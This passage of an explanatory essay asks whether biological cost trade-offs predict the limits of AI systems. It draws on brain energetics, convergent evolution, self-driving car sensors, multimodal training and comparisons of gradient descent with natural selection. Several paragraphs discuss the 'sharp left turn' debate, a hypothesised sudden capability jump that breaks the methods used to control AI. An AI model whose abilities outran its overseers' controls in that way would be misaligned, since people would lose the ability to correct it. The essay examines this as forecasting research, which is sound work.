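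The weakest part of Cannell's argument was his figure for wires. He pictured a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which loses some energy copying the bit to the next. Ege Erdil proposed testing the limit this implies against a real cable, and *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* quotes a calculation for 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. With a one-watt input signal, the cable loses 0.906 watts as heat and can carry up to 160 billion bits a second. The loss is less than 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^−15 joules) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's supposed minimum of about 10.

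Such a cable would not fit inside a chip, so the example does not directly help chip designers. The physicist Steven Byrnes, one of the four prizewinners, better explains why chips lose so much energy. Transistors need about half a volt to switch reliably, and designers use the same voltage in the wires between them. A wire could carry a readable signal at less than a thousandth of a volt, and the loss rises with the square of the voltage. Byrnes therefore thinks chips could in principle cut these losses about a millionfold, though he expects this to be very hard.

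Gietelink Oldenziel was at first sympathetic enough to Cannell's ideas to give a talk on them. By the end of the dispute he was "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid, although he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. The brain may well be efficient compared with computers that people know how to build, but the dispute gives no good reason to think that physics forbids much better computers.

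### More watts than a brain can use

Even if Cannell were right about the physics, efficiency is output per unit of energy, so we could infer little from a perfectly efficient 20-watt brain about a machine that could use 20 megawatts. A commenter on the prize announcement wrote that a machine with a person's abilities could use 1,000 times the brain's power and still cost less in electricity than the local minimum wage. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that much power, 20 kilowatts, would cost $2 an hour.

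| Power relative to a brain | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 watts | $18 |
| 100 times | 2 kilowatts | $1,750 |
| 1,000 times | 20 kilowatts | $17,500 |
| 1 billion times | 20 gigawatts | $17.5 billion |

Using a thousand times the brain's energy would cost $2 an hour. Cannell largely agrees. He had estimated that a human-level system on GPUs would use about a kilowatt, with power and cooling costing about $2,000 a year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress, replied that this was nothing for a machine with such abilities. Cannell argued that efficiency cannot be irrelevant, because a design that needed a billion times the brain's energy would probably be too expensive to train. The table supports him, but his own estimate for GPUs implies a far smaller gap.

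His second reply is that, by his figures, the world produces less than 5 terawatts, enough to run fewer than 250 million minds at 20 kilowatts each. He accepts that energy hardly restricts the first human-level machines, but he therefore thinks it would restrict a superintelligence, which he expects to need more computing than all human brains combined.

This limits how much artificial thinking the world can power, and only indirectly how good the thinking is. Another commenter observed that SpaceX's staff use about as many calories as the same number of ninth-graders. The staff can build rockets because of what they know and how they work together, which energy use doesn't measure.

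Cannell's argument works better for robots that move around, because they have to carry their energy supply, as animals do. He thinks this constraint is part of the reason robotics lags behind other AI. The brain's solutions to its energy problem are a useful guide for these robots, but a much less useful one for most AI systems, which run in buildings connected to the grid.

### Abilities that evolved recently

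Selection has had hundreds of millions of years to reduce the energy, heat and delay of nervous systems. One of Cannell's critics on LessWrong accepts that brains are probably efficient in these ways, but sees no reason to think the same of language, which is far younger. Efficient neurons can carry out an inefficient method of reasoning, just as an efficient processor can run a badly written program.

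Cannell replies that the human brain is a standard primate brain, scaled up about fourfold, with a few changes for language. Its learning machinery is much older than our species, and evolution had plenty of time to improve it. Language then let people learn from earlier generations, which he thinks explains most of the difference between humans and other apes.

The critic also raises the case of rats, whose brains presumably look nearly optimal on Cannell's measures too. Someone who had measured only rats could have wrongly concluded that no later animal would reason much better. Cannell can explain the difference between rats and humans by brain size and language, but this means that a larger brain can be more intelligent without more efficient tissue, and machines can be much larger than any skull.

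He does have some evidence that a larger brain eventually stops being an advantage. Whales and elephants have fewer obstacles to a large head than people do, yet their brains levelled off at neuron counts broadly similar to ours. The long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the folded outer part of a mammal's brain, and humans have about 20 billion. If three separate lineages levelled off at roughly the same point, perhaps something about intelligence caused it.

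### When unrelated lineages agree

In *Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment* (2023), Jan Kulveit and Rose Hadshar recommend using evidence from convergent evolution to predict what advanced AI will be like. *Convergent evolution* is the independent appearance of similar features in organisms with different origins. Sharks descend from ancient fish and dolphins from four-legged land mammals, but both have streamlined bodies because both have to move fast through water without wasting energy. Kulveit and Hadshar imagine alien scientists who have never seen water and know only the shapes and histories of Earth's animals. The aliens could probably work out a fair amount of physics from cases like sharks and dolphins. People are in a similar position with intelligence, since they have examples of it but no established theory.

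A feature that is merely common gives much weaker evidence. Many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a common ancestor. The success of these animals shows that hooves do no great harm, but it doesn't show that running on hard ground requires hooves.

Suppose that lineages facing a task evolve a certain solution 80% of the time if the task requires it and 20% of the time if it doesn't. Each lineage that evolves the solution independently then multiplies the odds that the task requires it by four. Three such lineages multiply the odds by 64, but three species that inherited the solution from one ancestor multiply them only by four. Each lineage that faces the task but doesn't evolve the solution divides the odds by four, so the calculation should include those lineages too.

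Tens of thousands of vertebrate species have two main eyes, but they inherited the pair from a common ancestor, so they amount to roughly one observation. Spiders and box jellyfish evolved many more than two. Organs for seeing may have arisen independently hundreds of times, according to Kulveit and Hadshar. Evolution is therefore good evidence that a machine moving around in daylight would benefit from vision, but very weak evidence that two is the best number of cameras.

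Convergence always depends on something the lineages already share. Kulveit and Hadshar point out that invertebrates hunting in the same water did not develop the shark's shape, so that shape seems to depend partly on having a backbone. Similarly, the brains of primates, whales and elephants are all made of slow cells that need food and oxygen, and they may have stopped growing at similar sizes because of those cells rather than anything about intelligence. Comparing animals, however many, therefore cannot show whether a similarity comes from the demands of a task or from biological constraints that all animals share.

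For that reason, Kulveit and Hadshar also look outside biology, at cultures, economies and technologies. Multicellular life arose independently at least 11 times, and its cells divide work much as people in an economy do. A pattern that appears in both biology and economies is more likely to extend to AI, perhaps as groups of specialized systems that work together.

One hypothesis is that intelligence evolved several times because of competition among social animals. An animal that models a fixed environment soon gains little from a better brain. If the most important part of its environment is other animals that are also getting smarter, the benefit keeps rising. Primates, elephants, whales and crows are all social, which is consistent with the hypothesis. If it is right, the point where more intelligence stops being worthwhile depends on the competition, and machines that compete with one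 another might have reason to become much more intelligent than any animal.

### Brains and artificial networks

Artificial neural networks let researchers compare brains with something that isn't alive. Neuroscientists show the same pictures to a macaque and to a network trained to recognize objects, then test how well the network's internal activity predicts the firing of the monkey's neurons. In the work Dittrich and Kinne review, the networks account for a substantial part of the predictable variation in firing in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. Their early layers best match the early visual areas, and their later layers match the later ones.

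Dittrich and Kinne think biological and artificial systems arrive at similar solutions because both have to compress their experience with limited resources. A network might learn to recognize boats by the water around them. This rule is short and usually works, but every boat on a trailer needs an exception. Dittrich and Kinne call the growing burden of exceptions an "exception tax". A rule based on the boat's shape may be harder to learn, but it still works when the surroundings change. A system that encounters enough variety, whether evolved or engineered, should therefore end up with features that stay reliable.

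The same theory predicts differences between brains and machines. Signalling uses scarce energy in a brain, so relatively few neurons are active at once. Artificial networks with plenty of computing power can keep far more of their units active. If this is correct, what a visual system represents depends largely on its task and should carry over to machines, but machines need not use as few active units because they need not share the brain's energy budget.

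However, Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge a strong rival explanation, which is that brains and networks may match simply because they process similar images, perform similar tasks and have similar designs. Engineers modelled many vision networks partly on the visual cortex, applying the same small filter across the whole image, so some of the resemblance was built in. To separate the explanations, they propose keeping the images and the design fixed while varying how much conditions change during training. Their theory predicts that a network trained on the kinds of change an animal encounters will match that animal's brain better, even if it is no more accurate on ordinary images.

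Training data made by people weaken the evidence further. People took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and chose the labels. A network that learns to give those labels has to divide up the world as people do. Comparing the network with monkey brains doesn't remove the problem, because monkeys and people inherited much of the same visual system. Language models depend on people even more heavily, since people wrote nearly everything they learn from. A model could organize meanings as we do because any mind would have to, or because it has learned to predict our sentences.

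A resemblance of the second kind is closer to inheritance than to convergence. Suppose, in the earlier calculation, copying gives a network a 70% chance of sharing a feature with the brain even when the task doesn't demand it. A match then multiplies the odds by 1.14 instead of four. A commenter on the prize announcement similarly cites research arguing that correlations between networks and brains are weaker evidence than they seem.

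Copying from humans is a less likely explanation for the simplest features. Networks trained on natural images usually develop edge detectors in their first layers, much like those in the first visual area of the cortex. Almost any picture contains edges, regardless of who took or labeled it. For more complex abilities, a better test would be a network that learned from a robot's own cameras, without human labels or text. If it still grouped objects as a monkey's brain does, the similarity would be much more likely to come from the world it learned from than from the people who built it.

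## What an added sense or skill costs a machine

A robot has as many cameras as its builders choose to pay for. If only living bodies have to economize, builders can keep adding faculties that evolution left out, but if every mind has to, machines should also lack some faculties that would help them, though perhaps the limit falls at a different point. Self-driving cars are a good first example because two companies have had to choose how many sensors to put on similar vehicles and have explained their choices.

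### Extra eyes on cars

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and detail, lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses, and radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, even in fog. The Jaguar cars in its fleet have 29 cameras each, according to Waymo's website, while a box jellyfish has 24 eyes. When Waymo (2020) introduced this fifth generation of sensors, it described a particular job for most of them. For example, some cameras see around a truck in front, and short-range lidars on the sides of the car cover its blind spots. The whole set performed better than the previous generation and cost half as much.

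Engadget's *Waymo's sixth-generation autonomous fleet has fewer sensors 'without compromising safety'* reports a cut from 29 cameras to 13 and from five lidars to four. Waymo (2024) also lists six radars. The company wanted to save money while keeping enough overlap for one sensor to cover for another. According to Waymo (2026), a new 17-megapixel image sensor lets the car see all round with fewer cameras than it would need with 5- or 8-megapixel sensors. If all 13 cameras use it, they record 221 million pixels between them, about as many as 28 cameras of 8 megapixels. A fourteenth camera became less useful because the first 13 captured more. Its price had not risen, since the new camera costs about the same as an ordinary car camera.

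Tesla has gone much further. Its current cars have eight cameras and no lidar, and at a company event in 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, compared lidar sensors to "a whole bunch of expensive appendixes", as Miller recounts in *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Natural selection may be unable to shrink the human appendix without first making it more dangerous, but Tesla could leave a part off its next car. It began leaving off radar in 2021, and a year later Electrek (2022) reported that it was also dropping its ultrasonic sensors. Tesla limited automatic steering to 75 miles an hour for about a year in cars without radar, and the first cars without ultrasonic sensors could not park themselves.

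*Andrej Karpathy, former AI head at Tesla, explains taking out sensors* (Templeton, 2022) summarizes a later interview in which Karpathy said that the price of the parts mattered less to him than the complexity. Engineers have to calibrate each sensor, adapt the software whenever a supplier changes a part, and store and process another stream of data. Karpathy argued that vision is necessary for driving and should also be sufficient, and that if it is, the drawbacks of extra sensors outweigh their benefits. Pflug made similar points about birds when he said that a third eye would need extra brain and that two eyes already work well.

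Musk has also argued that radar makes a car less safe. Teslarati quotes him asking in August 2025, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" On this account, an extra sensor can make a car worse even if the sensor is free. But Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) quotes private messages in which he accepted that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone but said that no such radar existed, so his complaint was about the radar of the time. Jesse Levinson, who co-founded the robotaxi company Zoox, told Templeton that more sensors do bring more noise and more work, but that a team that combines them well can still get a net benefit.

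Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees with part of Tesla's case. In Carscoops' *Musk Called Lidar A Fool's Errand* (2026), he says cameras alone are a reasonable choice for roughly matching a human driver. For a car that has to be far safer, he thinks weak sensing "leads to a safety curve that flattens out way too early". He also estimates that each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes about ten times as much work as the last. Dolgov and Karpathy both compare marginal benefit with marginal cost, and much of their disagreement comes from how safe they think the car has to be.

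Radar would fairly clearly have helped when glare or something in the air, such as dust, impaired a Tesla's cameras. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, that happened in these conditions while Tesla's driver-assistance system was running. We can't tell from nine crashes among an estimated 2.4 million cars how many accidents radar would have prevented, and the regulator suspects that there were other such crashes. Miller writes that Tesla quietly brought back a better radar in late 2023, but the regulator describes the driving system as relying only on cameras.

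Both designs now work well enough to carry passengers with nobody at the wheel. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter of 2026, and that Tesla's best week by late October reached 558,000. Karpathy predicted that other companies would eventually drop lidar and radar, but so far Waymo has dropped one lidar.

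Waymo's self-driving cars have lidar and Tesla's do not, though both drive on some of the same streets in Austin. Someone who knew only Tesla's cars could infer quite accurately that Tesla expected lidar to cost more than it returned, but would be wrong to conclude that no self-driving car will have it. Since this inference fails between two cars, it needs a good deal of support before anyone extends it from a bird to a computer.

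The price of car sensors has also fallen quickly, while the energy that a photoreceptor uses has not changed comparably. A leading lidar cost $75,000 or more in 2007, and by 2020 its maker could offer one for about $500 in large quantities, a fall of more than 99%. Miller estimates that the sensors and computers on a Waymo car cost more than $100,000 in 2019, compared with perhaps $2,000 for Tesla's cameras and computer.

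### Giving sight to a language model

Most artificial minds have no body to put a camera on. A language model takes in text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. To let it take in pictures too, developers usually add an *image encoder*, another neural network that divides a picture into small squares and turns them into lists of numbers the model can use like tokens.

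The developers then have to train the combined system on pictures and text together so that, for instance, it connects the numbers for a picture of a dog with the word "dog". This takes computing power and a large collection of captioned pictures, charts and questions about images.

Each picture a user sends makes the model do extra work. A picture 336 pixels square divides into 576 squares (24 × 24), each 14 pixels wide. If each square becomes one token, the model must process 626 tokens to answer a 50-token question about the picture, about twelve times as many as for the question alone. A question without a picture needs no image tokens and doesn't require the image encoder to run, whereas an eye uses energy even in the dark.

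*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) gives an idea of how large the first two costs are. The researchers trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, on a trillion tokens of text. They then added pictures and trained it further, using computing power equivalent to another 0.33 trillion tokens. Text still made up 70% of the data in this stage. Their encoder added 0.4 billion parameters that handle only vision, a little under a quarter of the language model's size. On text, the resulting model scored within a point of a text-only control.

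Extra capacity for vision did not always help. A rival design that gave images their own copy of the language model's layers had 3.5 times as many vision-only parameters but performed worse. A ready-made encoder from another project also did worse than the one trained from scratch, mostly on detailed tasks such as reading text in images and interpreting charts. The researchers suspect that its features did not suit a language model already trained on text. A skill developed elsewhere can therefore still take a lot of work to adapt to a new model.

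### Whether sight makes a model worse at text

If the trade-off view is right about minds in general, a model that learns to see should become worse at something else. There is some evidence for this. *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) cites several studies in which training on pictures lowered a language model's scores on text, and it reports the same drop in Basque. The drop was smaller when text-only examples made up 17% of the training set, and the paper suggests that even this may have been too little text.

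Small models trained on little data also seem to lose some language ability when pictures are added to their training. *Model Merging to Maintain Language-Only Performance in Developmentally Plausible Multimodal Models* (2025) found that a text-only model generally matched or beat one that had also learned from pictures. Averaging the parameters of the two models, with a weight of 0.3 on the text-only one, recovered some of the lost language ability. No animal can regain a lost ability by averaging its brain with another's.

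The 2026 studies, which mostly trained models on text and pictures from the start, found hardly any harm. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), every model trained on 250 billion tokens of text, and some also trained on up to 75 billion tokens of multimodal data. Adding the multimodal data barely changed the average score on 16 text benchmarks at any model size from 71 million to 3 billion parameters. Models trained on pictures were better at spatial questions, even text-only ones, and this advantage was much greater in the larger models. *More Than Seeing* (2026) compared matched training runs with and without the content of the pictures and also found nearly equal averages on 15 text benchmarks. The models trained with that content did better at coding and common sense, so they presumably did slightly worse at something else.

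Text may improve a model's handling of images more than images improve its language. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding text to a fixed amount of visual training improved the pictures a model generated, while visual data had little effect on its language. In a larger test, one model trained on 520 billion tokens of text and 520 billion tokens of video and other multimodal data, while another trained on text alone. After both had further training on questions about pictures, the first model answered such questions better.

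Adding sight still cost money in these results. The multimodal models in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* had as much text as the text-only ones and up to 30% more data in total. Somebody had to pay for the additional training, and could have spent the money on more text. A developer who could afford only 250 billion tokens would have had to replace some of the text with images. With a larger budget, a developer can add sight without taking away from the model's other abilities, and it is easier to enlarge a budget than for an animal to evolve a larger skull.

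This pattern suggests the loss in the earlier studies came mostly from pictures displacing text, or from networks too small for both. Negative transfer does occur, but a gain in seeing doesn't bring a fixed loss in reading, and in the larger models seeing improved one kind of reading.

### Skills that run only when needed

Developers can also add capacity without using all of it each time. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, some layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If a layer has 64 experts and each token passes through two, adding another 64 roughly doubles the layer's memory but hardly changes the arithmetic for each token.

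The experts in a mixture-of-experts network seldom specialize as neatly as their name suggests, so a developer can't expect to find one for chess and another for French. Still, the design lets a network contain more without doing more computing for each answer. A brain can do this only partly, because its silent neurons still need energy, while an idle expert mainly takes up memory.

Tools let a model use a skill that isn't built into its network. The model can send two long numbers to a calculator program and read back the product, search a database, or, as Hoel's reader suggested, run a chess program.

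Tools still add to a model's computation, because its input usually has to include a description of each one. If a description takes 200 tokens and the model has 50 tools, it processes 10,000 tokens of descriptions before it gets to the user's question. Developers can reduce this by having the model look up only the tools that seem relevant, but the search also takes computing power, and the model may choose the wrong tools. The problem resembles the one in Hoel's example of a corkscrew strapped to a sledgehammer, though a list of tools is much less of a burden than the tools themselves.

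### The cost of each use

A simple formula combines the two kinds of expense. If D is the cost of developing a skill, N the number of times people use it and I the inference cost of one use, then

cost per use = D/N + I.

Suppose a company spends $50 million teaching its model to read medical scans, and the computing for each scan then costs 0.2 cents.

| Number of scans | Development cost per scan | Inference cost per scan | Total |
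|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $50 | $0.002 | $50.002 |
| 100 million | $0.50 | $0.002 | $0.502 |
| 10 billion | $0.005 | $0.002 | $0.007 |
| 1 trillion | $0.00005 | $0.002 | $0.00205 |

If reading a scan is worth one cent to the company and inference costs 0.2 cents, the skill pays for itself after 6.25 billion scans. With enough scans, the development cost per scan falls close to zero, and only the inference cost matters. If inference cost two cents per scan, the skill would lose money however many people used it.

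Animals also spread the cost of a design over many copies. A fish inherits the genes for building an eye from its parents, and copying those genes takes very little energy. It then has to grow the eye and keep it alive. If G is the cost of growing the organ, U its upkeep over a lifetime and u the number of times that one animal uses it, the formula becomes

cost per use = D/N + (G + U)/u + I.

The extra term does not shrink as the fish population grows, because every new fish needs its own eyes. If an eye takes 1,000 units of food to grow and 9,000 to maintain, and the fish uses it 100,000 times, growth and upkeep come to 0.1 units per use, whether there are a thousand such fish or a billion. In a dark cave u falls to zero, but the fish still needs 10,000 units of food to grow and maintain the eye.

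Cars resemble fish in this respect, because each car needs its own lidar. A $10,000 set of sensors adds ten cents to each mile in a private car that lasts 100,000 miles, but two and a half cents in a robotaxi that lasts 400,000 miles. Levinson told Templeton that the price of special sensors is less of a barrier for a vehicle that works all day and charges for its trips. Templeton adds that each part raises a car's list price by two to five times what the part costs, so the same sensors could add $20,000 to $50,000 to the price of a private car. Tesla sells cars to drivers and Waymo sells rides, which accounts for some of the difference between their answers even if they agree about how well lidar works.

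An unused ability to process pictures adds only a little upkeep to a language model on a server. The owner must keep a copy of the parameters in the memory of each group of processors that runs the model, but one copy serves many thousands of people. When nobody is sending pictures, the processors can work on text, whereas an idle eye can't take on another organ's work.

### Prices, budgets and memory

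The inference cost can fall too. Templeton points out that the cost of digital technology has tended to fall sharply, and that people who bet on a technology staying expensive have rarely been right. If the price of computing a given answer fell tenfold, the unprofitable scan-reader's inference cost would drop from two cents a scan to 0.2 cents, and it could make a profit. A faculty that costs too much for a machine today may be worth having later, even if what it does stays the same.

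Such a fall makes existing abilities cheaper, but we can infer little from it about the price of the next improvement, which is the marginal cost that matters for how capable machines will become. Dolgov estimates that each additional nine of reliability takes ten times as much work as the last. If he is right, a tenfold fall in the price of that work lets a developer add only one more nine for what the last one cost.

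Developers also have to choose how to use their computing power. Finding a better algorithm takes experiments, and processors used for vision experiments aren't available for reasoning experiments at the same time. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* compared ways of adding sight at equal computing power, which is the comparison a developer with a fixed budget needs.

Cheaper computing may not reduce a company's bills either. When each unit of computing does more, it becomes worth buying for more purposes, so the company may buy more units and spend more in total. Its spending can't grow indefinitely, because it eventually has to earn the money back.

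Developers also have to wait for parts that haven't been made yet, however much money they have. A shortage of memory chips would directly affect mixture-of-experts models, because they use more memory to do less arithmetic. When memory is scarce, an idle expert that would otherwise seem nearly free takes up a chip that someone else would pay for.

### What the costs mean for each view

The evidence partly supports Kelly and Hoel. Machines have budgets, companies leave out useful parts, and the smallest networks lose some language ability when they are trained to process images. But the measurements don't support the stronger claim that every added ability must make a mind worse at the rest. Defenders of the trade-off view should expect the limit to be financial, and they would need to show that nobody will pay for the added abilities.

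Software largely avoids the cost of growing and maintaining an organ in every body, which makes this the best example for those who think the costs are specific to biology. An artificial faculty still requires resources, though. Musk had Tesla remove radar from its cars, reportedly against its engineers' advice, for reasons similar to those in biological cost arguments, and a data centre can run short of memory.

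The middle view has to separate the kinds of cost from their amounts. Any system with several eyes must process their signals and handle conflicts between them. Dust blocks visible light from reaching a camera, just as it does with an eye. These problems carry over from animals to machines, but the amounts do not, because an engineer can add a processor or switch to radio waves. The amounts have to be measured on machines.

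The difference between the two formulas suggests one prediction. An animal can seldom maintain an organ that it would use only once in its life, because the organ needs energy every day. A company with a billion users can afford to give its software a skill that each user needs only once, provided the skill costs little when idle. The absence of rarely used faculties in animals is therefore especially weak evidence that software will lack them. It is somewhat better evidence about a robot that must carry all its own sensors and batteries and will spend its life on one kind of task.

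## How training differs from natural selection

Waymo's engineers can compare the cost of a fourteenth camera with its benefit. Nobody makes that comparison for each of the billions of numbers inside a neural network, because gradient descent sets them automatically. The argument from biological cost therefore works for neural networks only if training removes parts that use more resources than they are worth, roughly as evolution does in animals.

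### One step of each process

Natural selection acts on a whole animal through the number of offspring it leaves, and every body part that uses food counts against that number. Gradient descent adjusts a network to reduce its *loss*, which measures how wrong its answers are on the training examples. A language model's loss depends on the probability it gave to each token that came next. The loss doesn't include the cost of electricity or the number of parameters the network used to reach its answers.

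An animal's number of offspring is a single figure for its whole life, and it doesn't show which genes helped. A useful mutation spreads only because its carriers have slightly more offspring on average, generation after generation. Gradient descent computes for every parameter whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and how steeply. In a network with a billion parameters, each step uses a billion such figures.

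Selection also needs a population whose members differ through random mutation and the reshuffling of genes. Gradient descent usually works on one network and changes all its parameters at once, in a direction calculated to reduce its error. Engineers choose the layers and connections beforehand, so ordinary training can weaken a connection but can't add a layer.

Animals inherit genes rather than finished brains. The three billion letters of human DNA hold about six billion bits, or one bit for every 33,000 synapses. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Dwarkesh Patel infers that evolution found a way of learning, since DNA has no room to store the strength of each connection. Developers can copy a trained network exactly, but they often start a new model from random numbers and carry over mostly knowledge about how to build networks. Hannun's *The Role of Evolution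 in Machine Intelligence* (2021) compares this knowledge to a lineage, because successful architectures and training methods persist and change from one research paper or program to the next. A developer who starts again can also drop a bad design at once, whereas every ancestor of an animal had to survive and breed.

### Small steps and unfinished parts

Gradient descent and natural selection both move mostly by small local improvements, so both can get stuck. Engineers reduce this problem by making networks larger than the task itself requires, whereas an animal would need extra food to maintain such a surplus. According to *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025), surplus parameters give gradient descent more ways off a plateau, where it would otherwise stop far from the best solution.

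Scott Alexander's imaginary eye, which was useless until all three of its parts were present, has a close counterpart in a network. Suppose a circuit has three parts with strengths a, b and c, and lowers the loss by g × a × b × c. The benefit per unit of added strength in the first part is then g × b × c, so if b or c is zero, the first part never starts to grow. But training begins from small random numbers, so the benefit is usually tiny rather than zero, and the parts can slowly strengthen one another. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, use a two-part version in a simulation so that one circuit is learned more slowly than another.

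The result changes if unfinished parts require upkeep. Suppose each part loses strength at a rate of 1% of its current strength, and g is 1. If all three parts start at 0.1, each gains 0.01 and loses 0.001, so the circuit grows. If they start at 0.005, each gains 0.000025 and loses 0.00005, so the circuit fades before it becomes useful. A trap like the one on Alexander's planet can therefore occur in training too, but in this example the parts fade only because of the upkeep, which ordinary training doesn't require.

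### Which part of biology training resembles

The comparison so far has matched gradient descent with natural selection. Byrnes, the physicist who won a prize for criticizing Cannell's estimates, thinks this is the wrong match. Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, is about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning a machine about as versatile as a person. He proposes this mapping instead:

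| Human intelligence | Machine learning |
|---|---|
| The genome | The source code for training and running a network |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the network |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained network |

The table has no row for evolution because engineers wrote the code. A later version in Byrnes (2025), *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, adds a row that compares evolution to an automated search over a few settings that people understand, such as the number of layers.

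If this mapping is right, gradient descent corresponds to a child's learning. Learning changes what a child knows, but we don't expect it to remove an organ that uses too much food. Engineers decide which parts a model includes and whether those parts are worth the resources they use.

Byrnes argues that automated search is best for programs that need little computation to run and are too complicated for people to write. A program that recognizes trucks is a good example, because it can label thousands of images a second and has to handle every shape and colour of truck. Learning algorithms are poorly suited to automated search because they can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, which would make trying out millions of them very expensive, and because they rest on a few simple principles that people can work out.

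Hannun drew the opposite lesson from biology. He thought intelligence was too complex to design by hand, and that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place during evolution, which lasted about a billion times longer than an individual's learning. He wanted researchers to put more effort into evolving networks. But he acknowledged that evolutionary methods had contributed little to the best systems and that human design usually worked better. Karpathy, the former head of AI at Tesla, told Patel in 2025 that "we're not doing training by evolution", so Byrnes's mapping seems closer to what developers do.

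### A billion updates and one

Some writers on AI risk expect a *sharp left turn*, a sudden jump in the range of things AI systems can do that also breaks the methods used to control them. They cite human history, in which abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards. AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) quantifies the difference between training and natural selection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, and attributes the growth in human abilities to a feature of evolution that AI development doesn't share.

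He assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years. Each person's brain then makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one change to the genome. When an animal dies, nearly everything it learned is lost, although many animals learn from their parents, and beavers inherit dams. Human culture let people pass on much more. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives, culture advances around 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

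On Pope's account, the jump came from billions of learning steps that had previously gone to waste. To reproduce it, a developer would have to build a learner whose goals ignored human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the process that built it, and leave it unsupervised. Developers have little reason to do this. Pope cites one method that used 10 to 40 times more computing in its inner learning process than in its outer one. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computing.

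He concludes that nobody should use evolution to forecast the pace of AI. By his analogy, if one carmaker's cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, other carmakers learn nothing about the safety of their own fuel tanks.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope's claim goes too far. He argues that if civilization had developed gradually over millions of years, everyone would have found a sudden jump in AI less likely, so humanity's sudden jump must count as some evidence for one in AI. He also thinks that AI systems helping with AI research would resemble humans teaching other humans, which is how Pope explains humanity's jump.

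Pope's reply has the same form as the earlier calculation about missing organs. He thinks that, given how evolution wasted learning, the human jump was almost certain whether or not minds in general tend to improve suddenly. If so, the jump is not evidence about other minds. Mowshowitz answered that if the jump was so predictable, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it, but that most people wouldn't find those mechanisms obvious without the human example.

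Pope's standard may be too strict for some uses of history, but it suits the argument from biological cost, which assumes that natural selection works against traits that burden an animal without enough benefit. If training doesn't penalize a trait in the same way, the trait's absence in animals is much weaker evidence that training won't produce it.

Pope does infer from human brains that there must be designs that need less data than GPT-4, because people learn while reading far less text than it was trained on. This inference depends only on what a brain can do, so it holds however the brain came about. But an inference from something evolution left out depends on why evolution left it out.

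Byrnes agreed in 2025 that evolution differs too much from AI training to support detailed lessons. But he thinks Pope's explanation of human progress is incomplete because it focuses on how people pass on ideas. People also reject bad ideas and build on good ones, and Byrnes expects AI systems that do all of this to advance far beyond what people have taught them.

### Between evolution and learning

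Some developers place training between evolution and individual learning. In Patel's (2026) interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentions that language models are trained on trillions of words, far more than people encounter. He explains part of this gap by saying that a model starts from random numbers, whereas a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs.

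Karpathy gave the example of a zebra that runs after its mother minutes after birth, too soon to have learned how. He called *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, "crappy evolution" because it gives the model a starting point for later learning. Patel objected that evolution supplies a method of learning, while pre-training supplies knowledge. Karpathy replied that pre-training supplies both, because a network that learns to continue patterns in text also acquires general ways of solving problems.

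The comparison with evolution became somewhat better when developers changed how they trained models to reason. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries something, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy as saying that training on problems with answers a program can check, such as maths puzzles, became a major new stage of training that year. The model writes out its reasoning, and the program checks the result. Ojha, in *Building Ghosts, Not Summoning God*, recounts Karpathy's complaint that a model may write a thousand words and receive a single bit of feedback, "good" or "bad". In pre-training, by contrast, every token gets its own score.

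This led to a suggestion that long written reasoning comes close to meeting Pope's conditions. The reasoning would correspond to an animal's lifetime, with many steps of thought before one update from outside. But training can change the network in response to the particular words in a successful piece of reasoning, while selection can't write what an animal saw into its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its trained parameters from one problem to the next, whereas each animal has to learn from the beginning. And even a million tokens of reasoning per update would be less than a thousandth of Pope's 1.2 billion.

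Reinforcement learning, like pre-training, can leave the cost of running the model out of the score. If the program checks only the answer, a model that reaches it in 10,000 words scores as well as one that needs 100, even though the owner pays for every word. Developers can discourage wasteful reasoning by subtracting a little from the score for length.

### What happens to an idle part

If part of a network has no effect on its answers, changing that part doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent leaves it as it is. Unlike a cave animal's unused eye, which takes energy to maintain and can mutate, the part adds no penalty in ordinary training and doesn't mutate.

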